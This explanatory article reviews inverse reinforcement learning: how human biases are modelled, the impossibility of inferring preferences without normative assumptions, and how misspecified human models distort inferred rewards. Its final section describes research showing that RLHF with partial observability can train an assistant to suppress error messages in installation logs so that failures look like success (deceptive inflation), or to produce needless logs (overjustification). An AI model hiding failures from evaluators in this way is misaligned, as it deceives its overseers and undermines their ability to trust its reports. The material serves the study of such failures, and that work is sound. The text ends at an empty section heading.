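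A rough model of the bias was often enough to beat the Boltzmann model. Observers usually did better than the Boltzmann model when they assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, and even when they mistook a short planning horizon for a low discount factor. But each simulated person had only one bias, and the observer knew roughly which, whereas the dieter could be impatient, forgetful and optimistic at the same time.

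### Limited attention and varying foresight

More recent work models where such biases come from. The driver who ignores ice, from the first section, is an example of limited attention. In the model used by Banerjee and colleagues, a driver picks a subset C of the objects on the road, plans as if nothing else existed, and then drives in the real environment. The probability of picking C is proportional to

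exp( value of the resulting plan − number of objects in C + bias )

A driver overtaking on a motorway usually tracks a car in the passing lane, because missing it could cause a crash. A car parked beside the road doesn't affect the plan, so the driver saves effort by ignoring it. The bias term captures habits such as overlooking ice. To infer these habits, the method sums over every subset of things the driver might have attended to and finds the biases that make the observed routes most probable.

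Banerjee and colleagues tested whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) could explain the same behaviour by adjusting the reward. They supplied the true reward and let the algorithm add noise, change the discount factor and add a bonus for driving on ice. The original simulated driver had visited two ice patches between traffic cones about equally often. The driver in the best IRL fit visited only the first patch, behaved more erratically and sometimes missed the goal. A more flexible reward function could have matched the behaviour more closely, but it would have implied that the driver had even stranger tastes.

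With the right model, the method could recover most biases from the behaviour of 1,000 simulated drivers. Biases about ice and cones were easier to estimate than those about parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers watch for parked cars almost regardless of habit, so their behaviour reveals little about the habit. In ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, 12 minutes of driving per simulated driver was enough to estimate three attentional biases. However, the method can infer what a driver overlooks only if the driver's reward is specified in advance, whereas IRL infers the reward from an assumed model of how the driver plans.

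Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, estimated rewards and planning depth together, using data from people in two simulated tasks. In one, 52 participants crossed a road on foot, and in the other, 47 drove on a motorway and tried to overtake. The method learns a single reward function and several policies, each of which adds up this reward over a different number of steps. It then learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation. The table shows how often each method's most probable action matched what participants did in episodes held out from training.

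| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL, no limit on foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Mix of planning depths fixed within an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mix of planning depths varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copying actions without inferring a reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting foresight vary clearly improved the predictions but changed the inferred reward much less. The new method's rewards correlated with those of standard IRL at 0.75 in the first task and 0.86 in the second. Rewards from two runs of the new method correlated with each other only slightly more, at 0.80 and 0.87. The gain therefore came mostly from a better account of how people plan. Better prediction also does not show that the inferred reward is right, since direct copying predicted best and infers no reward.

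Some independent evidence suggests that the inferred planning depth reflects something real about the participants. In the driving task, people who scored higher on motor impulsivity changed their planning depth more when another vehicle was close, with a correlation of 0.42 after adjusting for their scores in the game. The corresponding result for crossing the road was weaker and could have been due to chance.

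### Any want fits some way of planning

All of these methods start with a list of biases that a researcher wrote down. Ideally, a system would learn each person's biases and preferences from the same behaviour, but Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this is impossible without further assumptions.

In their notation, a person's planner p turns the reward function R into the policy π = p(R). They give the system all of π, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can output the same policy whatever the reward is. The dieter's behaviour is therefore compatible with loving cake, hating cake or caring only about the colour of the plate.

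That planner belongs to the first of three pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate. The table applies all three to the dieter, along with an ordinary explanation and its negation.

| How the dieter plans | What the dieter wants | What a helper would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed script and ignores rewards | Nothing | Any outcome is as good as any other |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To do exactly what they do, including eating the cake | The dieter never makes a mistake |
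| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | To do anything except what they do | Every action is a mistake |
| Plans sensibly but gives in to temptation | To keep to the diet, and to enjoy cake a little | Offer fruit instead |
| Does the same planning with every reward reversed | To break the diet | Offer more cake |

All five explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so no observation can distinguish between them. This is worse than the ambiguity that remains under a correct human model, which an observer can reduce by watching the person in new environments. Here, the ambiguity remains even though the system already has a full description of what the person would do in every environment.

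A system that acts on its conclusion can do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever policy the system follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. This is because every reward function R has a negative, −R, which swaps the best and worst policies. The system's regret under R is the gap in reward between its policy and the best one, and its regret under −R is the gap between its policy and the one that was worst under R. The two regrets add up to the whole gap between best and worst, so at least one of them is half that gap or more.

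For example, suppose a helper can serve cake or not, and doesn't know whether the dieter values cake at +1 and no cake at −1 or the reverse. If the helper always serves cake, its regret is 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. If it tosses a coin, its average regret is 1 in both cases. No rule can guarantee an average regret below 1. But this is a worst-case bound for a system that can't rule out any reward function. A helper with good reason to think that most dieters want to keep to their diets would expect to do much better.

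### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists regularly face several theories that fit the data equally well, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule would not exclude the fixed script in the table, although the script may look like a contrived explanation.

They measure the complexity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Every pair that fits the dieter's behaviour generates it when the planner is applied to the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The three degenerate pairs come close to this minimum, because each needs only a few lines of code beyond a program for the behaviour. For the second pair, those lines give a reward of 1 to the action the dieter would take and 0 to all others.

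The explanation that most people would accept has to contain more, because it describes both what the dieter does in each situation and how far this falls short of what they want. An account of even a single bias would have to include many details, such as how the bias varies in strength from case to case. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

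Under a typical simplicity prior, each extra bit in an explanation's program halves its probability. If the sensible account of the dieter is 20 bits longer than the fixed script, it starts out about a million times less likely. Observing the dieter's behaviour doesn't change that ratio, because both explanations predict it equally well.

The negated pair poses a separate problem because it is about as complex as the pair it reverses. It adds only two minus signs, one in the planner and one in the reward. Favouring simpler pairs therefore doesn't help a system decide whether to offer the dieter fruit or more cake.

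### How far the argument reaches

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the sensible account of the dieter and every other explanation takes a million symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which converting any pair into a degenerate or negated one adds at most a small number of bits. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. This loophole seems small in practice, because such conversions take a few lines in any ordinary language, and a language built to favour the sensible account would have the desired answer written into it.

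A more serious gap is that Armstrong and Mindermann do not prove that the sensible account is longer. They show that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length, but the sensible pair could be close to it too, since even a very complicated explanation can be the shortest one available. If brains really do work by combining something like wants with something like planning, the shortest program for the dieter's behaviour might have to contain both. The fixed script would then be slightly longer than the sensible account, because the script would have to include that account.

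Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part only as a conjecture, supported by indirect evidence. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about which choices in well-known puzzles are rational. If several accounts of someone's errors seem reasonable, choosing between them requires information that isn't in the behaviour. The long failure to find a simple method is also evidence, though not proof.

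The same trick seems to work on physics, where a theory could consist of an empty initial state and a "law" that lists every event in history. Physicists don't worry about this much because their theories have to predict experiments, including ones nobody has run, and a list of past events wouldn't help with those. In the dieter's case, all the predictions are already settled, and the question is which parts of the behaviour to count as mistakes.

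Even if the sensible account were the shortest, its negation would be almost as short. Other measures of simplicity don't remove the problem. Counting a program's running time doesn't rule out the fixed script, because it runs about as fast as the behaviour itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses one of them on weekdays and another at weekends.

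Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions it can't derive from observation about what people want or what counts as a mistake. The theorem doesn't show how strong these have to be. Assuming that people get what they want more often than chance would rule out the reversed dieter. But it wouldn't distinguish a dieter who gives in to temptation from a cake lover who only talks about dieting, which is the kind of case a helper is likely to face.

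### Learning the error across many tasks

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a few such assumptions achieve. Their example is a student who allows two weeks for a paper, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. An observer who blames impatience might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and a system trying to help might then delete the draft so the student could write it again.

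One approach is to assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough on its own, because a person with the opposite preferences, whose planning was also reversed so that it aimed at what they least wanted, would behave the same way in every task. The approach therefore adds one of two further assumptions, either that the system has been given the person's preferences for some of the tasks or that the person's planning is close to optimal.

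Their planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns action probabilities. If some rewards are known, the method works as follows:

1. Adjust the network until it reproduces the person's behaviour in the tasks with known rewards.
2. Freeze the network.
3. In each remaining task, adjust the reward until the network's output matches what the person did.

When the rewards are unknown, they first train the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjust the network and the rewards together. Starting near optimality makes the reversed solution unlikely.

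They tested both versions in random 14-by-14 grids with six kinds of simulated people: optimal, myopic, overconfident, underconfident, and naive or sophisticated about temptation. Each kind also had a version with Boltzmann noise. The table shows the share of the maximum reward a system earned by planning with the inferred reward, averaged over the six kinds.

| Human model | People without noise | People with noise |
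|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% |
| Network learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network learned from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% |
| Network learned with neither | 3% | 3% |
| Exact calculation that assumes optimality | 96% | 48% |

Learning the planner was safer than committing to either standard assumption. Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that learning the bias does not make up for the inaccuracy of a neural planner. That is true for people who made no random mistakes. The exact calculation did best for them, even though most were biased. For people who did make random mistakes, it did far worse than the learned planners because it could not account for those mistakes.

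The performance of the network that learned with neither assumption supports the impossibility result. It earned almost no reward, yet it was the best at predicting behaviour. In new grids it correctly predicted 72% of an optimal person's actions, compared with 64% for the network with a near-optimal start. A developer choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that had learned almost nothing useful about what people want.

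These were simulated people who made the same kind of error everywhere. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because real people probably have different biases in different areas of life. A system could learn how impatient the dieter is from a game with known cash prizes, but the dieter may be more patient with money than with cake.

### What people say, and how others judge them

Asking people which of their actions were mistakes only produces more behaviour, because speaking is behaviour too. This includes statements that sound like direct evidence, such as the dieter's "I wish I hadn't eaten that". Christiano (2015), in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, imagines a system with a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The table would include the person's answer to every possible question, yet Christiano considers it a wide-open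 problem to infer from the table what the person wants.

The system can treat what people say as evidence once it assumes something about when they mean it. Suppose 60% of people who would rather have refused the cake express regret, and 10% of those who are glad they ate it also express regret, out of politeness. A statement of regret then multiplies the odds that the cake was a mistake by six. This assumption is much weaker than a full theory of human error, and it distinguishes the two explanations that the "better than chance" rule could not, but it can still mislead. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people tend to overlook their own biases.

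A system could also rely on how other people would judge the dieter. The impossibility result applies to human observers too, yet people often agree about one another's wants and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. A system could try to adopt these assumptions. Language models may already have absorbed many of them from human writing, which would help explain why they can suggest plausible reasons for someone's behaviour. But the system would also adopt any prejudices people share, and where cultures disagree, someone would have to choose whose assumptions to use.

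Another source of evidence is the process that produces the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob acts as if his is stronger, and she calls his bet. She may be trying to win money, because the odds favour her, or trying to flatter Bob by losing, because his confidence suggests he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites, but the action is the same. If Alice were a computer program, her code would show whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when they are good or bad. Even then, someone reading the code would have to trust that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that. Human brains have no labels, so someone would first have to work out what their internal states mean.

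How much this matters depends on the task. Christiano thinks simple error models are good enough in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, where people act roughly rationally. To design a city or run a company, a system would have to make better decisions than the people it learned from, and it would have to rely entirely on the error model to identify which parts of their behaviour to leave out. Christiano doubts that such a model would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour.

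## How far a small error in the human model distorts the inferred reward

A designer can study people's biases, learn them from data or ask people about their mistakes, but no human model will ever match a person exactly. The designer can tolerate small mismatches if they cause only small errors in the inferred reward, and each improvement to the model then brings the system closer to what people want. But if small mismatches can cause large errors, nobody can tell whether a fairly good model is good enough.

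Two mathematical analyses seem to give opposite answers. Hong and colleagues conclude that reward inference improves as the human model does, although they also prove one discouraging theorem. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that even a slight mismatch can ruin the inference. In both analyses the system starts with a human model, whereas the impossibility result in the previous section concerns a system that has to learn the model and the reward together.

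### Measuring the mismatch

Hong and colleagues measure the mismatch by KL divergence. For each action, divide its true probability by the probability the model gave it and take the logarithm, then average over the actions the person takes:

KL(true ‖ model) = Σ P_true(a) × ln( P_true(a) / P_model(a) )

The result is zero if the two sets of probabilities agree, large if the person often does things that are very unlikely under the model, and infinite if they do something that is impossible under the model.

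Suppose the scenic path really is worth 1 unit more to the walker than the street. A Boltzmann model with β at 1 predicts that the walker takes it 73% of the time, but this walker is slightly more erratic and takes it 70% of the time. The KL divergence between the actual and predicted choice distributions is about 0.002. Using the model, the observer infers from the 70% that the path is worth about 0.85 units more than the street (ln(0.7/0.3)), an error of 0.15.

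Hong and colleagues describe a reward by a list of numbers, such as the value of reaching a goal, and measure the reward error as the squared distance between the inferred list and the true one. They considered instead measuring how badly a system would perform with the inferred reward, but that loss cannot be bounded if the system might act in any environment, because some environments amplify even a tiny disagreement between two rewards.

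### An error in the worst possible place

Their discouraging theorem applies to any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations. For any limit on the KL divergence between the assumed model and the person's actual behaviour, however small, there is a possible person who stays within the limit in every state and for every reward, but whose inferred reward has a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. The theorem holds even if every demonstrated action is the one the person was most likely to take.

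One example is like a thermostat dial that turns from 0 (cold) to 1 (hot), with an unknown parameter for how warm the person likes the room. The observer sees the person turn the dial once, all the way to hot, and infers that the person likes heat. In fact the person likes the cold but greatly overrates a narrow range of settings at the hot end. If that range is narrow enough, the KL divergence between the assumed and actual human models is close to zero, yet the inferred preference is almost as wrong as it can be.

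With continuous actions, the "most likely" action is the one with the highest probability density. The density in the sliver is very high, but the sliver is so thin that this person would hardly ever set the dial there. The observer has therefore seen a very unrepresentative action, and the person's bias happens to affect exactly the setting that was observed. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, and it is hard to think of a psychological bias that would work this way.

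### When the error stays in proportion

Their more hopeful theorem needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the unknown reward number. The condition requires the curve to bend downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c. Then

average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

where the KL divergence is averaged over the states the person visits, and the reward error over the datasets they might produce. Because the error is squared, halving the guaranteed error takes a KL divergence four times smaller.

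For the walker, the bend is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of taking the scenic path. If the designer assumes that the path is worth at most 2 units more or less than the street, the smallest bend, c, is about 0.1. The bound on the squared error is then 20 × 0.002 = 0.04, so the error is at most about 0.2. The actual error was 0.15. If the designer allows differences of up to 5 units, c falls to about 0.007 and the error bound rises to about 0.8. The curve is nearly flat for strong preferences because someone who almost always takes the better route behaves much the same whether it is 4 or 5 units better.

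Intuitively, log-concavity means that once an action has become less attractive as the reward number rises, it can't become attractive again as the number rises further. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. But Hong and colleagues found a simple exception, a 3-by-3 grid in which going up is the best move if the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. An observer who sees a person go up has to choose between two separate ranges, and a small error in the model could lead the observer to choose the wrong one.

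They also bound the KL divergence that results from particular biases. If the person's discount factor is γ\* and the model's is γ̃, it is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ\*| / ( (1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*) )

A similar bound covers false beliefs about the dynamics. Both bounds are proportional to the size of the bias, but the constants can be huge. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the formula gives 500. If the unknown reward lies between 1 and 4, the squared error can't exceed 9 anyway, so the bound doesn't help unless c is above 100. Experiments provide better evidence that such biases do little harm.

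### Tests on grids and a landing game

In three small grid worlds with lava along the way, a simulated person could walk to a goal worth 3 units or stop at a waypoint worth 1. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The observer knew everything except the value of the goal. Some of the simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping, so they headed for the goal even when the route was dangerous. Others were short-sighted and preferred the nearer waypoint.

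In all three grids, the reward error grew less than proportionally with the KL divergence. The size of the bias predicted the reward error less reliably. In one grid, underestimating the chance of slipping caused a larger reward error than in the other two, but it also changed the person's behaviour more, so the KL divergence was larger too.

Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in the game Lunar Lander, where the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad. The simulated players either misjudged the power of their thrusters or had not finished learning the game.

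In a test with real people, Hong and colleagues recorded 10 players and trained a single policy to imitate them all. The players tended not to allow for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then gave the observer human models that mixed a near-optimal player with the imitation policy in different proportions. The observer located the pad more accurately as the imitation policy's share increased.

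These results are encouraging, but every test had only one unknown number, and in the test with real players, each new model moved straight towards the right answer. Real improvements to a human model may be less direct. For example, a researcher might correct one bias but leave another that had been cancelling it out.

### A distance based on rankings

Skalse and Abate object to measuring reward error by squared distance. Multiplying every reward by 100 produces a reward function that is far from the original but ranks all policies in the same order. If the rewards are all tiny, reversing every sign changes them very little but reverses the ranking of policies.

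They instead use a distance from a family called STARC, short for standardised reward comparison, which Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) introduced in *STARC*. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Consider all the rewards that differ from the given one only by potential shaping or by redistributing reward over next states. Neither change affects the ranking of policies. Pick the smallest of these rewards, measured by the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
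2. Divide it by its size, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Do the same for the other reward, and take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A reward that favours some policies over others has a distance of 0.5 from a reward that favours none. The walker's inferred reward of 0.85 has a distance of 0 from the true reward of 1, because both favour the scenic path and differ only in scale.

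Skalse and colleagues proved that a small distance between two rewards is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. They also compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments. The correlation between distance and regret was about 0.86, compared with 0.78 for two earlier measures.

### Which errors are harmless and which are not

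Skalse and Abate then ask how a person's behaviour can differ from the human model if the inferred reward must stay within some small distance of the true one. If the model assumes Boltzmann rationality, the person must behave exactly as a Boltzmann-rational person with a slightly different reward would.

An error of any size in β passes this test because it only rescales the inferred reward. The same is true of an error in the noise level α of the maximum-causal-entropy model.

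Small changes in behaviour can distort the inferred reward much more. Skalse and Abate show that no continuous human model is robust to them. A model is continuous if a slight change in the reward changes behaviour only slightly. If the scenic path is worth 0.01 units more than the street, the walker takes it 50.25% of the time, and if it is worth 0.01 less, 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference, which gives a distance of 1.

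In this example the walker loses almost nothing from the mistake, because they hardly care which way they go. The distance is still large because it measures that loss relative to what is at stake. Requiring rewards to have some minimum size doesn't remove the problem, since a reward can be large and still consist almost entirely of shaping. A designer would have to assume that the preferences left after step 1 aren't too weak to rule the problem out.

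Errors in the discount factor or the dynamics are the most serious. Skalse and Abate prove that any such error, however small, can make the distance between the inferred and true rewards exceed any threshold below 0.5. This applies to all three standard human models. For the discount factor, the result requires only that the person's actions affect what happens next.

### A discount factor that is off by 0.01

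The discount result follows from potential shaping. If a person discounts at γ, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to their reward leaves their behaviour unchanged. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the economists Magnac and Thesmar described this ambiguity in 2002.

Now suppose the system assumes a discount factor of 0.99 but the walker's is really 0.98, and all the walker's true rewards are between 0 and 1. The system can add any shaping term for 0.99 to its answer and fit the behaviour equally well. Splitting the term shows what it does at the walker's real discount factor:

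0.99 Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [ 0.98 Φ(s′) − Φ(s) ] + 0.01 Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is harmless at a discount factor of 0.98, but the rest is an extra reward of 0.01 × Φ(s′) for entering state s′. If Φ is 1,000 in the park and 0 elsewhere, the system's reward function adds 990 for entering the park and subtracts 1,000 for leaving one step later. Discounting that penalty by 0.99 reduces it to 990, which cancels the gain, but discounting it by 0.98 reduces it to 980 and leaves a net gain of 10, far more than the true rewards, which are at most 1. A helper that planned with this reward at the walker's own discount factor would send them through the park whenever it could. If Φ were −1,000 in the park, the helper would give up almost any true reward to keep them out.

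A better estimate of the discount factor doesn't remove the worst case. If the walker's true discount factor is 0.989, the extra reward is only 0.001 × Φ(s′), but a Φ(s′) of 10,000 brings it back to 10 units. The same arithmetic applied earlier when designers deliberately made a system more patient than the walker, but here the difference is unintended and comes from a slightly wrong estimate.

Errors about the dynamics have a similar effect. Suppose a hilltop is clear on 51% of days, but the system's model uses 50%. A reward of 500 for a clear view and −500 for fog averages 0 under that model, so adding it doesn't affect the fit, but its true average is 10.

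### Why both analyses can be right

The damage in these examples depends on how large Φ can be, but the tests by Hong and colleagues excluded Φ. The only unknown in their grids was the value of the goal, and changing that value cannot create a bonus for entering one square and a penalty for leaving it.

The same discount error does much less harm when only one number is unknown. Suppose the walker can have 1 unit now or a goal worth 3 units ten steps away, and the observer has to infer only the 3. If the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.98, they will infer 3 × (0.98/0.99)¹⁰, or about 2.7. If the goal is 50 steps away, the inferred value is about 1.8. The error is substantial but bounded, and it shrinks as the assumed discount factor gets closer to the true one.

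| | Hong and colleagues (hopeful theorem) | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Possible rewards | Those described by a fixed list of numbers | All reward functions |
| Rewards that fit the data best | One, by assumption | Usually infinitely many |
| Reward error | Squared distance between the numbers | Difference in the ranking of policies |
| Type of result | Average over datasets | Worst case with unlimited data |

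Skalse and Abate fairly point out that several rewards fit equally well in most real problems, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether log-concavity usually holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. But Skalse and Abate's worst-case theorem doesn't show how often an algorithm would choose a misleading reward. For example, nothing would lead an algorithm that favours small rewards to infer a bonus of 990 for entering a park.

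Even a simple limit on the rewards helps. If the system considers only rewards between 0 and 1, a Φ that is zero everywhere except in the park can be at most 1 there, which leaves at most 0.01 units of extra reward. Φ could build up gradually along a long route, but never beyond 100, so the extra reward is at most 1 unit per step. That can still be as large as the true rewards.

In their longer article, Skalse and Abate examine whether such assumptions would change their conclusions. An assumption about the person's true reward isn't enough, because for every true reward there is a misleading one that fits the behaviour equally well. A rule for choosing among the rewards that fit equally well isn't enough either, because it will be badly wrong for some true rewards. Assuming that the true reward belongs to a particular set, and limiting the system's answers to that set, might help if the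 true reward really is in it.

The hopeful result is more relevant to narrow tasks, such as route planning, where designers can list the few things that matter to people. The pessimistic result is more relevant to a system that learns a flexible score for every situation, because a neural network can represent shaping terms as easily as real preferences.

### Recent results between the two

Several newer papers prove that reward error stays in proportion to other errors, usually after adding a rule that picks one reward among those that fit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) does this by fixing the zero point of the rewards. Errors in the estimate of the person's policy then carry over to the inferred reward, multiplied by factors that depend on how well the data cover the environment and by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. When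 γ is 0.99, 1/(1 − γ) is 100.

*Beyond Imitation* (2025) instead adds a penalty on the reward function. If the penalty has curvature of at least μ, the reward error is at most 1/μ times the policy error, much like the 2/c bound. However, the reward error here is the distance to the reward that the method would infer with perfect imitation, which may not be what the person wants.

These two results concern imperfect estimates of the person's behaviour, but others deal directly with false assumptions. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) allows the system to have somewhat wrong beliefs about the state of the world. The resulting bias shrinks roughly with the square root of the average belief error, so reducing the belief error to a quarter halves the bias. Villin and colleagues' guarantee for people who depart from the human model also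 covers a wrong noise level, provided the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

A system may also be able to estimate the discount factor rather than assume it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) considers experts who want the same thing but differ in patience, such as clinicians who wean patients off a treatment more or less aggressively. In many applications, the experts' combined behaviour determines both the shared reward and each expert's discount factor. Rawat and Rust also cite Abbring and Daljord (2020), who recover the discount factor by restricting the rewards. Both approaches still assume each person has a constant discount factor, which the dieter in the previous section doesn't have. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) examines what behaviour reveals about such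 people.

### What a designer can check

A designer can check some of these conditions. With unlimited data, the 2/c bound needs log-concavity only for the assumed model, and the designer can calculate that model's curvature because they wrote it. If the curvature is zero in some direction, the bound guarantees nothing. A designer can also repeat the inference with several plausible discount factors and see whether the recommended actions change. This is worth doing because, as Skalse and Abate note, published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

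The KL divergence in the theorem is harder to check, because it compares the person's behaviour with the model's predictions under the true reward, which nobody knows. Testing predictions on new data doesn't measure it. In the walker's case, a model with β at 1 and an inferred value of 0.85 correctly predicts that the walker takes the scenic path 70% of the time. The observer would see a perfect fit, with no sign that the inferred value was off by 0.15. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on their bound when its conditions fail could get a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it.

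Designers can directly measure the mismatch between the model and people's actual behaviour only where they already know what people want, as in a game with cash prizes. A result from such a game may not hold in other settings, such as when a dieter decides whether to eat cake.

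## When the evaluator cannot see everything

The human models in the previous section were wrong about how people plan or what they believe about the world. A model can also be wrong about what a person saw. Someone who rates an AI assistant's work often sees only a final answer or a short log and has to guess the rest. The Bradley-Terry formula behind RLHF leaves out this guess and assumes that each comparison is based on everything that happened.

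*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that, under this assumption, a system learns how good the work looks. In some cases, the best way to make the work look good is to deceive the evaluator.

### How good the work looks

Let s be the full sequence of events, o(s) the part the evaluator sees, and G(s) the return, which is the discounted total of the rewards along s. The evaluator's belief B(s′ | o) gives a probability to each sequence s′ that might lie behind the observation o. The observed return is the average return under this belief:

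G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) × G(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible sequences s′. The evaluator's choices between two sequences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with observed returns as the rewards. Standard RLHF fits the same formula with G in place of G_obs. If the same events always produce the same observation, then with unlimited comparisons it learns G_obs, up to a constant, and uses it as if it were G. Training then favours the policy with the highest average observed return, J_obs, instead of the highest average true return, J. Lang and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation has the same problem.

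The evaluator can err in either direction:

- Overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
- Underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to some reference policy, if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs. It shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower J, which means the evaluator is better informed but the policy performs worse. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour each week. The student could report on last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan. If the report takes the whole hour, the adviser knows more about the work but the meeting achieves less.

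Their main theorem concerns a policy that is optimal for J_obs but not for J. Compared with a truly optimal policy that does not also maximise J_obs, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is simple. For any sequence, E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G, so averaging over the sequences a policy produces gives

J_obs = J + average E⁺ − average E⁻

Suppose a policy is 2 units worse than the best one but looks 1 unit better to the evaluator. The evaluator's errors must account for the 3-unit difference. The evaluator must overestimate this policy more than the best one (deceptive inflation), underestimate it less (overjustification), or both.

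Training rewards whatever behaviour produces observations that look good to the evaluator, so the proof does not require the system to intend anything or to have any idea what the evaluator thinks.

### Hiding an error message

Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an assistant that installs software while the evaluator reads only the log. The assistant first installs a graphics driver, worth 1 unit. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. Success adds 10 units and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also hide a failure by suppressing error messages, which subtracts 1 more unit.

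If the log mentions the driver but not CUDA, the assistant either stopped or hid a failure. An evaluator who thinks these equally likely would value the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 6) = −2, which is higher than the value of a visible failure, 1 − 5 = −4. The table assumes that the installation succeeds half the time.

| Policy | True value | Apparent value if the evaluator is 50% sure that silence hides a failure | Apparent value at 90% |
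|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and suppress errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

At 50% suspicion, RLHF selects the policy that suppresses errors. Above about 83%, it selects the honest and truly best policy.

Making the evaluator more suspicious does not always help. If the installation works only 10% of the time, the assistant should stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1 unit, compared with −2.5 for trying the installation and logging errors. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that silence hides a failure values stopping at −4.4. RLHF therefore selects the attempt with visible errors. This is overjustification, because the assistant makes a bad attempt only to show that it isn't hiding one. RLHF never selects stopping here, however suspicious the evaluator is, because suppressing errors always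 looks better. A hidden failure produces the same log as stopping, and the occasional success produces a better one.

### Printing a log that nobody wants

In the other example, the assistant has installed the programming language Python and can add NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the installer prints only errors, so silence means either that NumPy is installed or that the assistant never tried. A "verbose" option also confirms success, but the evaluator dislikes the long log, which subtracts 1 unit. Compared with stopping after Python, a quiet success is worth 5 units and a failure −1. The installation again works half the time.

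| Policy | True value | Apparent value if the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means success | Apparent value at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after Python | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install NumPy quietly | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install NumPy with a verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A trusting evaluator rewards the assistant for doing nothing, and a sceptical one rewards it for printing an unwanted log. The quiet installation never earns the highest reward, whatever the evaluator believes, because doing nothing guarantees a silent log, while trying to install might produce an error.

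Lang and colleagues checked these calculations by fitting reward models to the choices of a simulated evaluator and computing the best policy for each. They varied the evaluator's belief and the penalty for hiding errors or printing long logs. In the CUDA example, the learned policy switched exactly where the theory predicted, and in the NumPy example it did so in all but four settings. These experiments confirm the algebra for very small worlds, but they did not test how real evaluators form beliefs.

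### Why the evaluator cannot simply allow for it

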